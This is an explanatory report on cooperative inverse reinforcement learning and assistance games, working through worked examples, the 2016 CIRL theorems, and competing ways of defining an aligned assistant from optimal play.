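# Optimal play in an assistance game as a definition of an aligned AI assistant

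## Background: rewards, beliefs and learning what a person wants

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a robot both work toward the person's goal, but only the person knows what that goal is. "Robot" here means any AI system in the helping role. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model and offered it as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to get an autonomous system to act in ways that add to what people value. The proposal suggests that a robot is aligned by definition if it does the best it can for a person whose wants it does not know. One reason to hesitate is that the robot may start from bad guesses about people, and another is that the easiest way to satisfy someone may be to change what they want.

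Most of the literature uses "assistance game" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL) interchangeably. But Dylan Hadfield-Menell described CIRL on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, as the simplest kind of assistance game.

The worry behind the model dates back at least to Wiener (1960), who warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people who start a machine too fast for them to interrupt need to be certain that they have given it the purpose they actually want, and not "a colorful imitation" of it. One of his examples was a bottle factory, set to maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner by making unsaleable bottles. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse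 reinforcement learning*, gave algorithms for it. The 2016 paper turned that one-sided inference into a game for two players. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies how a human and an assistant can learn to play the game well over many rounds.

### Rewards, policies and hidden wants

A reward function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person likes better. For example, a household robot might make one hot drink for one person each morning. A coffee lover might value a cup of coffee at 2 and a cup of tea at 1, while a tea lover might value tea at 2 and coffee at 1.

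The standard form for a planning problem of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states the world can be in (kettle cold, kettle hot, coffee on the table) and a set of actions. It also has transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on how things got there. A policy is a complete rule for acting, which assigns an action, or probabilities over actions, to every state. Its expected reward is the probability-weighted average of the total it brings in:

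E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected reward. If a robot knew it served a coffee lover, its optimal policy would just be to boil water, grind beans and serve the coffee.

The robot in the example does not know whether the person wants coffee or tea, so it faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see part of the state and has to rely on observations that carry information about it. The hidden part here is the reward parameter θ, which determines the person's reward function. The set Θ of values the robot considers possible contains only "coffee" and "tea". Since the robot cannot condition its actions on θ, it conditions them on its belief, the probabilities it assigns to the values of θ after everything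 it has seen so far.

That belief has to start somewhere. The prior over rewards is the set of probabilities the robot gives to the values of θ before it observes anything. Suppose the prior is 30% coffee and 70% tea. The robot then sees the person reach for the coffee tin. People reach for the wrong tin now and then, so suppose that coffee lovers reach for the coffee on 73 mornings in 100 and tea lovers on 27. Bayes' rule gives the updated probabilities, the posterior:

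P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) / P(action)

The denominator is the probability of the action, summed over both kinds of person. For coffee, the result is 0.73 × 0.30 / (0.73 × 0.30 + 0.27 × 0.70), or about 54%.

Before the glance at the tin, tea had an expected reward of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 and coffee had 1.3. Afterwards, coffee has 1.54 and tea has 1.46, so the better choice is now coffee.

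The robot might also ask. Suppose the question annoys the person enough to lower the reward by 0.2, and the person answers truthfully. Asking is then worth 2 − 0.2 = 1.8 whatever the robot believes, which is better than acting on a guess unless the robot is already more than 80% sure. Asking helps more after the glance than before it, because the glance moved the robot from fairly confident to nearly undecided. The robot asks because answers lead to better drinks, so nobody had to program curiosity into it.

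If the robot has no way to learn more, its uncertainty doesn't affect what it does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that such an agent can replace its distribution over reward functions with the average reward function and behave exactly as before. A robot stuck at the 30/70 prior would serve tea every morning, just like a robot certain that the person valued tea at 1.7 and coffee at 1.3.

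### Inverse reinforcement learning and its two flaws

The robot inferred something about θ from watching a person act, which is a simple case of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Ordinary planning produces behaviour from a reward function, while IRL infers the reward function from behaviour. In *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) distinguish IRL from behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring their purpose, and trace the idea of IRL to Kalman's 1964 work on optimal control.

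Ng and Russell found that the main difficulty is degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions fits any given behaviour. Someone who makes coffee every morning may value coffee at 2 and tea at 1, or coffee at 200 and tea at 1. The behaviour even fits a reward of zero for everything, since making coffee is then as good as any other action. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell picked a reward function that separates the observed behaviour as sharply as possible from the alternatives. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) combined a prior with the evidence of the expert's actions and kept the resulting probability distribution over reward functions, as the kitchen robot does, rather than picking one.

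Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in the plan to solve value alignment by watching people, learning their reward function and acting on it.

First, the robot should not adopt the human's reward function as its own. If a person's morning behaviour shows a desire for coffee, the robot should not come to desire coffee itself. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a naive robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee. A useful robot would have the coffee ready while the person is still washing. This problem is easy to solve by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing reward for the human. As the robot learns, only its estimate of that reward changes.

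The second, deeper flaw is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as if no robot were there. The 2016 paper calls this the assumption of "demonstration by expert". A robot watching someone make coffee as fast as possible sees which tin they use, but it does not learn where they keep the spare beans or what they would drink if the beans ran out. A person who wants help tomorrow would explain the steps and show the robot where the spare beans are, even though today's coffee would take longer. The robot might also ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Standard IRL does not allow for the explanations or the questions. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of language on AXRP, saying that under IRL a person cannot describe a goal to the system in words and can only show it how they would like it to talk.

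The 2016 paper used a simulation to measure how much less a robot learns when a human demonstrates a task efficiently instead of instructively. A simulated human moved around a grid while the robot watched, and the robot then acted alone from a random starting square. An expert demonstrator went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned where that square was and little else. An instructive demonstrator, whose route took account of what the robot would infer, visited both areas of high reward. Over 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the instructive routes did better on every measure in the paper, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing θ. The robot ran the same IRL algorithm in both conditions, so the gain came entirely from the demonstrations. The demonstrators were algorithms, so the result doesn't show how close real people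 come to teaching this way.

Earlier models left out teaching because they treated the human as part of the environment. In 2014, for example, Fern and colleagues described assistance this way, as a decision problem with a hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead made the human a player who chooses a policy and has a reason to choose an informative one.

### The noisily rational human

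The figures of 73 and 27 mornings in 100 came from a formula. To turn behaviour into evidence the robot needs a human model, an assumption about how a person with a given θ acts. If the model were a person who never errs, one reach for the wrong tin would mislead the robot completely. The usual choice is a noisily rational human, also called Boltzmann-rational, who picks better actions more often but not always:

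P(a | θ) = exp(β × Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β × Q(a′; θ))

Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to a person with parameter θ, and the sum runs over every action a′ open to them. The number β measures how reliable the person is. With two options, the formula gives the probability of choosing the better one as 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d)), where d is the difference in value between the two. In the kitchen example, d is 1, and the table gives the results for four values of β.

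| β | Coffee lover reaches for coffee | Tea lover reaches for coffee | Robot's belief in "coffee" afterwards, from a 30% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 54% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% | 90% |
| ∞ | 100% | 0% | 100% |

At β = 0, the person chooses at random and the robot learns nothing from the choice. As β grows, the same choice is stronger evidence of what the person wants, so the robot's conclusions depend heavily on the value of β, which its designers usually have to assume.

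The formula also makes errors rarer when more is at stake. If the two drinks differed in value by 5 instead of 1, a person with β = 1 would choose the worse one less than 1% of the time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give a principled reason for using the exponential in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. If we know only how well a person does on average, the exponential pattern has the highest entropy of all the patterns of choice with that average, so it adds no further assumptions about how the person chooses.

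*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) applies the formula to demonstrations, to comparisons between two options and to the moment when a person hits an emergency stop. The formula is also the usual model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on people's choices between pairs of outputs. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the common version in this field sets β to 1. The survey adds that researchers cannot work out β from choices alone unless they already know the rewards behind some of them. This is because β and the values appear in the formula only as a product, so a person with β = 2 acts exactly like a person with β = 1 whose likes and dislikes are twice as strong.

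The notation differs between these papers. This report multiplies by β, so a higher β always means closer to perfectly rational. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues divide by β, so β = 0 is a perfectly rational human and β = ∞ a random one. A β of 3 in this report corresponds to one third in theirs. The experiments in the CIRL paper use the letter λ, with larger values for more rational behaviour.

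### What a definition of alignment is for

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that "alignment" has many definitions, not all of them compatible. Choosing among them requires some idea of what a definition should do.

A definition of alignment should classify cases correctly. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. In his example, an assistant thinks the person likes apples and goes out to buy some, when the person prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it is trying to do what the person wants. On his definition, knowing more about the person's preferences would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a different view, on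 which a system is aligned when it reliably carries out the tasks people give it. On that view, a robot that tries to do what people want but keeps spilling the coffee is misaligned.

Results alone are a poor guide to whether a system is aligned. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one can happen to cause none, so the standard has to be set before anyone knows the results. For example, a kitchen robot built to push one brand of coffee serves the right drink every day to someone who likes that brand, but few people would call it aligned.

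A definition should also state what designers are to aim at, but Christiano calls his own extremely imprecise. He says that it is unclear how to apply "trying" to a machine, and that "what H wants" (H being the person) is even more problematic. An engineer cannot check a design against either phrase. The assistance game replaces what the person wants with θ, and trying with the maximization of expected reward. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool, which can supply targets but not a method for reaching them.

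The two jobs can conflict, and the rival definitions drawn from the game differ mainly in which job they do better. Scoring the robot by the person's true θ fits the idea that an assistant should really help, but no designer can compute that score, because θ is exactly what the robot doesn't know. Designers can calculate a score based on the robot's own beliefs, but a robot can then pass even if its prior assigns zero probability to the person preferring coffee. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, so that probability stays at zero whatever the robot observes. The robot keeps serving tea to a coffee lover while doing the best it can by its own beliefs.

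## The assistance game and its optimal solution

Any standard drawn from the assistance game depends on the game's exact rules. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. This is a Markov decision process in which two players, a human H and a robot R, both act and both receive the same reward. They write it as a list of parts:

M = ⟨ S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ ⟩

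R means the robot, and R(…) means the reward function. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a small cooking game to show what each part does. H and R prepare a meal together from bread, meat and tomatoes. H wants either a sandwich (two units of bread and one of meat) or tomato soup (one unit of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes), but cannot tell R directly which one.

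| Part | Meaning | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players see | How many units of each ingredient are ready |
| Aᴴ and Aᴿ | Actions open to H and to R | Prepare one unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| T | Probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | Whatever the players prepare is added to the total |
| Θ | Possible values of the reward parameter θ | "Sandwich" and "soup" |
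| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | The reward that both players receive | 1 when the meal H wants is ready, otherwise 0 |
| P₀(s₀, θ) | Probability of each starting state and each θ | Nothing is ready, and the two recipes are equally likely |
| γ | Discount factor | A meal counts for more if it is ready sooner |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. H sees θ and R does not. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions. They then see each other's actions and receive the reward, and T determines the next state. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that only the person sees the reward, so R cannot use it to work out θ. In some versions, the players take turns, with H moving first and R seeing H's move before responding.

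A policy can use everything that a player has seen. H chooses actions on the basis of θ and the whole history of states and actions, while R has only the history. The value of a policy pair is its expected total reward:

V(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ], with (s₀, θ) drawn from P₀

A policy pair is optimal if it has the highest value. The value is an average over everyone H might be, so an optimal pair can serve people with unusual preferences badly if it serves the rest well enough.

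H teaches and R learns only because a better-informed R produces more reward for H; neither activity is rewarded in itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer must design incentives for an employee with their own desires. In a CIRL game, R has no desires of its own, and the whole problem comes from R not knowing θ. If people could write down the correct reward function, they could just program it in.

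The same definition covers narrow and general assistants. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that a chip-design assistant would differ from a general one mainly in what it can do and where it works, and perhaps somewhat in its prior. A robot that can only design circuits can't use information about how H takes their coffee, so an optimal one would not spend effort finding out.

### The shared prior and the fixed θ

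In this definition, P₀ is both the distribution from which θ is drawn and R's prior over rewards. R's starting belief is therefore correct by construction. If R gives soup a probability of one half, then half of the people who might play the game want soup. H also knows P₀ and sees everything R sees, so H can calculate R's belief at any point, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) points out. H can then choose actions partly for their effect on that belief.

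In the paper's published reviews from NIPS 2016, a machine learning conference, one referee found it "strange to assume that both agents know" the distribution of θ and suggested that P₀ could simply be the robot's prior belief. This is more plausible for a real robot, but R's belief may then be wrong about the people it serves, and H may have to guess what R expects.

The definition doesn't specify where P₀ should come from. On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell said that the designer of a product with many users could fit the prior to data, while someone studying worst cases should consider as broad a set of reward functions as possible. He added that most work on assistance games lacks a rigorous account of priors.

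The definition also assumes that H knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. Hadfield-Menell thought that how realistic this is depends on what θ stands for. If θ is something like a welfare function in moral philosophy, which measures what would be good for the person overall, it may well stay fixed, but people can hardly observe it in themselves. If θ is what someone feels like having today, they know it, but it will be different tomorrow.

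Later versions of the game relax these assumptions. In the assistive multi-armed bandit, described by Hadfield-Menell, H learns θ by trying things. Someone who has never had tea or coffee might choose tea first and dislike it, so a robot should not treat that first choice as a settled preference. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, θ can change every round, but the sequence is fixed before play begins and cannot depend on the players' actions.

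### One planner in place of two

Finding an optimal pair looks extremely hard at first. When several actors share a goal but see different things, their planning problem is a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Each actor may need beliefs about the other actors' beliefs as well as about the world. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) proves that the problem is NEXP-complete for two or more actors, even over a limited number of steps, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

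CIRL games are easier to solve because little of the information in them is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a method from *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012). The method treats decisions as made by an imaginary coordinator, who sees only the information that all the actors share and gives each actor a rule for turning its private information into an action.

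Nayyar and colleagues illustrate the reduction in search with two actors who share one yes-or-no observation. Each actor also has a private yes-or-no observation and has to make a yes-or-no choice. An actor could face four combinations of observations, so it has 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, and there are 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of strategies to compare. The coordinator already knows the shared observation, so a rule only has to cover the two values of the private one. That leaves four rules per actor and 16 pairs of rules for each value of the shared observation. The coordinator compares 32 pairs in total instead of 256 and finds an equally good solution.

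In a CIRL game, R has no private information and H's only private information is θ. At each step, the coordinator therefore picks one action for R and one decision rule for H, which assigns an action to every θ. In the cooking game, it might tell R to prepare meat and tell H to prepare bread if H wants a sandwich or tomatoes if H wants soup. The coordinator does not know θ, but it sees what H does and updates its belief about θ. This makes it a single agent in an ordinary POMDP, in which each hidden state combines a world state and a value of θ.

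This is Theorem 1 of the 2016 paper. For every CIRL game there is a single-agent POMDP with |S| × |Θ| states, and for every policy pair in the game there is a policy in the POMDP that earns the same total reward. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, proves it by having the players and the coordinator simulate each other. H and R both see everything the coordinator sees, so each can simulate the coordinator and carry out their own part of its instructions. The coordinator can copy any policy of R's because R has no private information. It can also copy any policy of H's by issuing, after each history, a rule giving H's action for each θ. The coordinator's best policy therefore gives an optimal pair, which the players could agree on before H sees θ and then follow separately.

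The coordinator's instructions include a rule for H. R only has to compute this rule, and H follows it. R needs to know the rule because it determines what H's actions reveal about θ. One NIPS referee called the original proof either wrong or unclear because R cannot carry out H's rule, but the proof doesn't require R to do so.

As a corollary, the players don't need to remember the full history to play optimally. An optimal agent in a POMDP needs only its belief about the hidden state to choose its actions. Since everyone can see the world state, the only uncertainty is about θ, and the coordinator's belief about θ is the same as R's. So there is always an optimal pair of policies in which R acts only on the current state and its belief about θ, and H acts only on those two things and θ. R's belief is therefore a sufficient statistic for the history.

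To form that belief, R needs to know both H's actions and H's whole policy, including what H would have done if H had wanted something else. For example, H's preparing bread proves that H wants a sandwich if H would have prepared tomatoes for soup, but it is no evidence of what H wants if H would have prepared bread either way.

The reduced problem is still large, because the coordinator must choose among |Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ| actions at every step. That is 4² × 4 = 64 actions with two recipes and more than four million with ten. Malik and colleagues later found an algorithm that removes the exponential factor. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes a system for a game with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible reward parameters.

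### What perfect coordination assumes

An optimal pair is the best that H and R can do if they coordinate perfectly before H sees θ. The cooking game shows why this coordination matters. Both recipes need exactly one unit of meat, so suppose R prepares that first. If, in the same step, H prepares bread when the goal is a sandwich and a tomato when the goal is soup, R then knows the recipe and they finish the meal in the next step. They would finish just as quickly if H prepared bread for soup and did nothing for a sandwich. Both pairs are optimal, but bread signals a sandwich in the first and soup in the second. If H follows the first pair and R follows the second, R will respond to bread meant for a sandwich by preparing a tomato, which ruins the sandwich.

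The players can also get stuck in an equilibrium that is not optimal. Each player's policy is then a best response to the other's, so neither can do better by changing alone, even though a better pair of policies exists. Hadfield-Menell proved that some CIRL games have such equilibria. In the proof, H demonstrates a task on ground where lava makes no difference, and R later chooses between a world with lava and a world without it. Half of the people who might be H like lava exactly as much as the other half dislike it, and H can choose among several equally good routes in the demonstration.

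If H picks among these routes at random, R learns nothing about whether H likes lava and can only guess. As long as R ignores the route, H has no reason to choose it carefully. Both would gain if one route meant "likes lava" and another meant "dislikes lava", but neither can start using this code alone. The reverse code would work just as well, so even players who want to use a code might pick different ones. For the same reason, a designer who improves the two policies in turn, each time finding the best response to the other, may end up with a suboptimal pair. Nayyar and colleagues make this point about teams in general.

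Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that computing an optimal pair is not the same as solving the game. Their reduction assumes that someone can program both actors to follow an agreed policy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality", although it might help in training people to be better teachers. R's half of the pair also relies on H never making a mistake. Malik and colleagues note that if H sometimes picks a worse action, the reduction's policy for R may no longer be optimal.

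When the host of AXRP asked how to think about equilibrium analysis in these games, Hadfield-Menell answered "Carefully." He thinks it is mainly useful for showing the limits of communication. If R would still be unsure about part of θ under the best possible pair of policies, then cleverer behaviour can't remove that uncertainty, and H and R need more interaction before R acts on its own.

He also described how strange the best pairs can get. Suppose H's moves in a small maze carry no penalty and serve only to inform R. H could then ignore the maze and use left and right as binary digits to spell out a reward function in as much detail as they liked. Such a code carries far more information than an honest attempt at the maze, but if R decodes it wrongly, there is no limit to how badly R might act. In many codes, a small change would make R minimize the reward. R can interpret an honest attempt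 by assuming only that people do roughly what they want. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* also treats a shared code as valuable, since its guarantees for players who learn separately are stronger when they start with an agreed way of translating sequences of human actions into policies for the assistant.

### Paperclips and staples

The main worked example in the 2016 paper is an apprenticeship game, which has a learning phase, in which H can show R things, and a deployment phase, in which R acts alone. H needs office supplies, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that fixes how much H values paperclips compared with staples. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth

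θ × p + (1 − θ) × q

At θ = 0.49, for example, a paperclip is worth 0.49 and a staple 0.51. R's prior over θ is uniform. In the learning phase, H makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. In the deployment phase, R makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

The game is easiest to solve backward, starting with the deployment phase. By Theorem 2, R's best policy in that phase is to maximize reward for the mean θ of its belief. Only the mean matters, as with the kitchen robot that had no way to learn more. If the mean is m, then 90 staples are worth 90(1 − m), 90 paperclips are worth 90m, and 50 of each are worth 50. R should therefore make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. For example, if R learned only that θ was between 0 and 1/3, it would act as though θ were 1/6 and make 90 staples.

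Now suppose that H behaves as an expert, ignoring R and choosing the two items worth most. These are two staples if θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips if it is above. At exactly 0.5 all three choices are equally good, and in the paper the expert makes one of each. A robot that expects this behaviour draws the conclusions in the table. The last column gives the total reward to someone with θ = 0.49.

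| H makes | R's mean θ afterwards | R makes | Total reward | At θ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 0.25 | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 0.50 | 50 of each | 51 | 51.00 |
| 2 paperclips | 0.75 | 90 paperclips | 92θ | 45.08 |

At θ = 0.49, an expert makes two staples, because they are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth only 1. R takes this as a sign that H much prefers staples and makes 90 of them, for a total of 46.92. If H makes one of each instead, H gives up 0.02 at first but teaches R more about its preferences, and the total rises to 51.

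The lesson is worth giving whenever 51 is more than 92(1 − θ). The two are equal when

92(1 − θ) = 51, so θ = 1 − 51/92 = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

By symmetry, the upper threshold is 51/92 (about 0.554). H's best response is to make one of each whenever θ is between the two thresholds, whereas an expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

The lower threshold is slightly above 4/9, the point at which a robot that knew θ would switch from staples to 50 of each. The gap exists because H gives up some value to teach R. At θ = 0.445, R's switch to 50 of each would gain only 0.05, while H would lose 0.11 by making one of each instead of two staples.

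These numbers prove Theorem 3, which states that in some apprenticeship games, H's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations is not to give one. If H does behave as an expert, R's best response is still to infer θ by IRL and maximize the mean reward. But in these games, an H who knows that R works this way has a reason to behave differently, so expert demonstration and IRL together are not an equilibrium.

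Teaching raises the expected total over all values of θ from 69, when both sides play the expert version, to about 69.27. The average gain is small because teaching changes H's choice for only one person in nine. If R knew θ from the start, the total would still be only about 69.28, so teaching recovers nearly all of what is lost to R's ignorance, through a single choice among three options.

R can benefit from H's teaching without changing its own policy. If R learns that H is teaching, it can infer from two staples that θ is below 41/92, with a mean of about 0.22, and it still makes 90 staples. If H makes one of each, the mean is still 0.5. The players therefore reach an equilibrium after H adjusts once to R. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac identify a class of assistance games in which one round of such adjustments, first by H and then by R, always reaches an optimal pair of policies.

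A NIPS referee asked whether the result depends on H and R having different abilities. In this example it does. If R could make only two items, as H can, the three totals would be 4(1 − θ), 2 and 4θ. The middle one would never be the largest, so an expert demonstration would be H's best choice for every θ. Teaching is worthwhile here because R can make 100 items if it mixes and only 90 if it does not. Theorem 3 is only an existence claim, so this example proves it but doesn't show how often the effect appears.

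### Teaching a robot on a grid

The paper's grid experiment is better evidence on this, because the demonstrator steers the same robot that later acts alone, with the same moves. In that experiment, R learned more from instructive routes than from expert ones. The reward of each square is a weighted sum of features, and θ is the list of weights. The features measure how close the square is to certain points on the map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew each weight at random between −1 and 1 and tested maps with 3 features and with 10.

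R's IRL algorithm looks for a reward function that accounts for the feature totals along the demonstrated route. Finding the perfect lesson for such a robot would take too long, so the authors used an approximation. Their instructive demonstrator takes the route τ that maximizes

φ(τ) · θ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the route, and φ_θ is the list R would expect, on average, from someone with the true θ. The first term is the reward H collects. The second is a penalty for misleading R, weighted by η. When η is zero, the penalty disappears and H demonstrates as an expert would.

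| Measure (lower is better) | 3 features, expert | 3 features, instructive | 10 features, expert | 10 features, instructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Divergence between R's likely routes and the right ones | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Error in R's estimate of the rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Regret here is the reward R loses in the deployment phase by acting on its estimate of θ rather than the true θ. Teaching removes almost all of this regret with 3 features and about three quarters of it with 10, even though with 10 R's estimate of the rewards hardly improves. R can evidently act well without knowing all of θ, as long as it knows the parts that affect where it should go.

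The comparison probably overstates the benefit of teaching a little, because the regret figure measures only R's performance after the demonstration and leaves out what H gave up by taking a less rewarding route. A NIPS referee wondered whether the result came from allowing only one demonstration. An expert who went straight to the best square from several different starting points would reveal more of the map, but the experiment did not test this.

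The experiment also varied β, the level of rationality that R expects of H, and let the instructive demonstrator adapt to it. Regret was lowest at intermediate values. If R expects H to move at random, it learns nothing from H's route. If R expects perfection, it considers only the best route for each θ, and many values of θ share the same best route, so H cannot show R which of them is right. If R expects some deviation from the best route, it can learn from how H deviates.

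Lazarski and Fernández Fisac work out how far a robot can get if it expects a perfect expert. In their example, H and R are building one of two shapes out of blocks and have so far stacked one block on another. For shape A, the only good next move is to put a block at the side. For shape B, the side and the top are equally good, so an expert who wants B would choose the side half the time. Suppose R starts with a 20% belief in A and sees H put a block at the side. Its new belief in A is

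1 × 0.2 / (1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

R still thinks B is more likely, so it completes B. Putting the block on top would not have helped, since that move fits only B. Whenever R's starting belief in A is below one third, an H who wants A cannot stop R from building the wrong shape, however rational R assumes H to be. Under the optimal pair, an H who wants B always builds on top, so only an H who wants A builds at the side. Placing the block at the side then raises R's belief in A from 20% to certainty.

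## Three ways to turn optimal play into a definition of alignment

In the cooking game, a robot that takes bread to mean soup does perfectly with one person and ruins the meal with another. So whether R plays optimally depends not just on R, but also on which human it is playing with and whose probabilities are used to calculate the expected reward.

Hadfield-Menell uses two ideas of optimality in his thesis: whether R's policy is a best response to a given human policy, and how well the two players do as a team. He needs both because a designer can program R but not the person, and "game theory does not predict human behavior perfectly". But "a given human policy" could mean how people actually act or how R believes they act, and these lead to different definitions of an aligned robot.

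### Whose prior and whose human model

Let V(h, π; P) be the expected total reward when the human follows policy h, the robot follows policy π, and θ comes from the distribution P. The table gives the condition that each standard places on the robot's policy πᴿ.

| Standard | R is aligned if | Prior | Human model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | (h, πᴿ) ∈ argmax V(h′, π; P₀) over all pairs (h′, π), for some h | The game's prior, P₀ | An ideal partner for R |
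| Actual-human | πᴿ ∈ argmax V(h_true, π; P_true) over all π | The true distribution of θ among the people R serves | The way those people really behave |
| Own-belief | πᴿ ∈ argmax V(h_R, π; P_R) over all π | R's own prior | R's own human model |

The joint standard requires that R could reach the highest possible total with some partner, but no real person has to behave like that partner. The actual-human standard scores R with real people, including their mistakes, and its formula does not include R's beliefs. The own-belief standard uses R's beliefs instead of real people's behavior.

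The three standards agree when R's prior is correct and people follow the human half of an optimal policy pair, as R expects them to. If R plays the other half, it meets all three standards. The standards don't differ under the 2016 definition because R's prior is correct by construction and the reduction to a single planner supplies the matching human policy.

One might instead ask R to do as well as a robot that knew θ. The benchmark for this is

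V_known(P) = E[ max over (h, π) of the total reward for θ ], with θ drawn from P

The maximum is now inside the average, so the players can use a different pair of policies for each θ, whereas in the joint standard R must use the same policy for every θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this the oracle value and compare the two players to a "hive mind". In their grid experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured regret against a narrower version of this benchmark.

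The benchmark is too strict as a definition of alignment. The kitchen robot with a 30/70 prior could earn 1.8 by asking which drink the person wanted, and 1.7 by guessing tea. A robot that knew θ would earn 2. Asking is the best an uninformed robot can do, but it earns less than 2, so the benchmark would classify the robot that asks as misaligned, along with one that never asks. The same would be true of any robot that still had to give up some reward to learn something. The benchmark is more useful for measuring how much reward is lost because R doesn't know θ, which here is 0.2.

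### Two unlabelled buttons

Suppose the kitchen robot has two unlabelled buttons. Each morning H wants either tea or coffee, with equal probability, and presses left or right. R then serves a drink, which is worth 1 if H wanted it and 0 otherwise. The table gives the expected reward for each pair of policies.

| | R takes left to mean tea | R takes left to mean coffee | R ignores the buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
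| H presses left for tea, right for coffee | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| H presses left for coffee, right for tea | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| H always presses left | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The joint standard accepts both robots that use the buttons and rejects the one that ignores them, because no human policy can raise that robot's score above 0.5. But a robot that meets the joint standard will score 0 every morning if H follows the opposite convention, while the rejected robot gets half the drinks right with any human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in a footnote that having several optimal pairs creates a coordination problem, and left it to future work.

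The actual-human standard requires knowing which convention people use. If a fraction q of them press left for tea and the rest do the reverse, a robot that takes left to mean tea scores q and one that takes it to mean coffee scores 1 − q, so the right convention is the more common one.

Sometimes no robot can satisfy both standards. Suppose 70% of people want tea, and 60% of people use the left button to mean tea, regardless of which drink they want. A robot that takes left to mean tea is right 60% of the time. A robot that ignores the buttons and always serves tea is right 70% of the time, and no other policy does better. The actual-human standard therefore requires R to ignore the buttons. The joint standard forbids this, because an ideal partner could always get the right drink from a robot that reads the buttons.

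R meets the own-belief standard by maximizing its expected score under its own beliefs, regardless of the best convention or the common one. If R is 90% sure that left means tea, it meets the standard by serving tea when H presses left. Its expected score is 0.9, even in a house where left doesn't mean tea and its actual score will be 0.

Hadfield-Menell found the same problem as with the unlabeled buttons in a more natural setting, the assistive bandit, where H is still learning which of several options is best. Each round, H suggests an option, R chooses one, and only H sees whether it succeeded. Suppose H suggests R's last choice again after a success and a different option after a failure. R can then infer from H's next suggestion whether its last choice succeeded, and can learn as well as if it saw the rewards itself. If H did the opposite, the suggestions would carry just as much information,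 but an R that expected the usual pattern would mistake every success for a failure, and the pair could end up minimizing H's reward.

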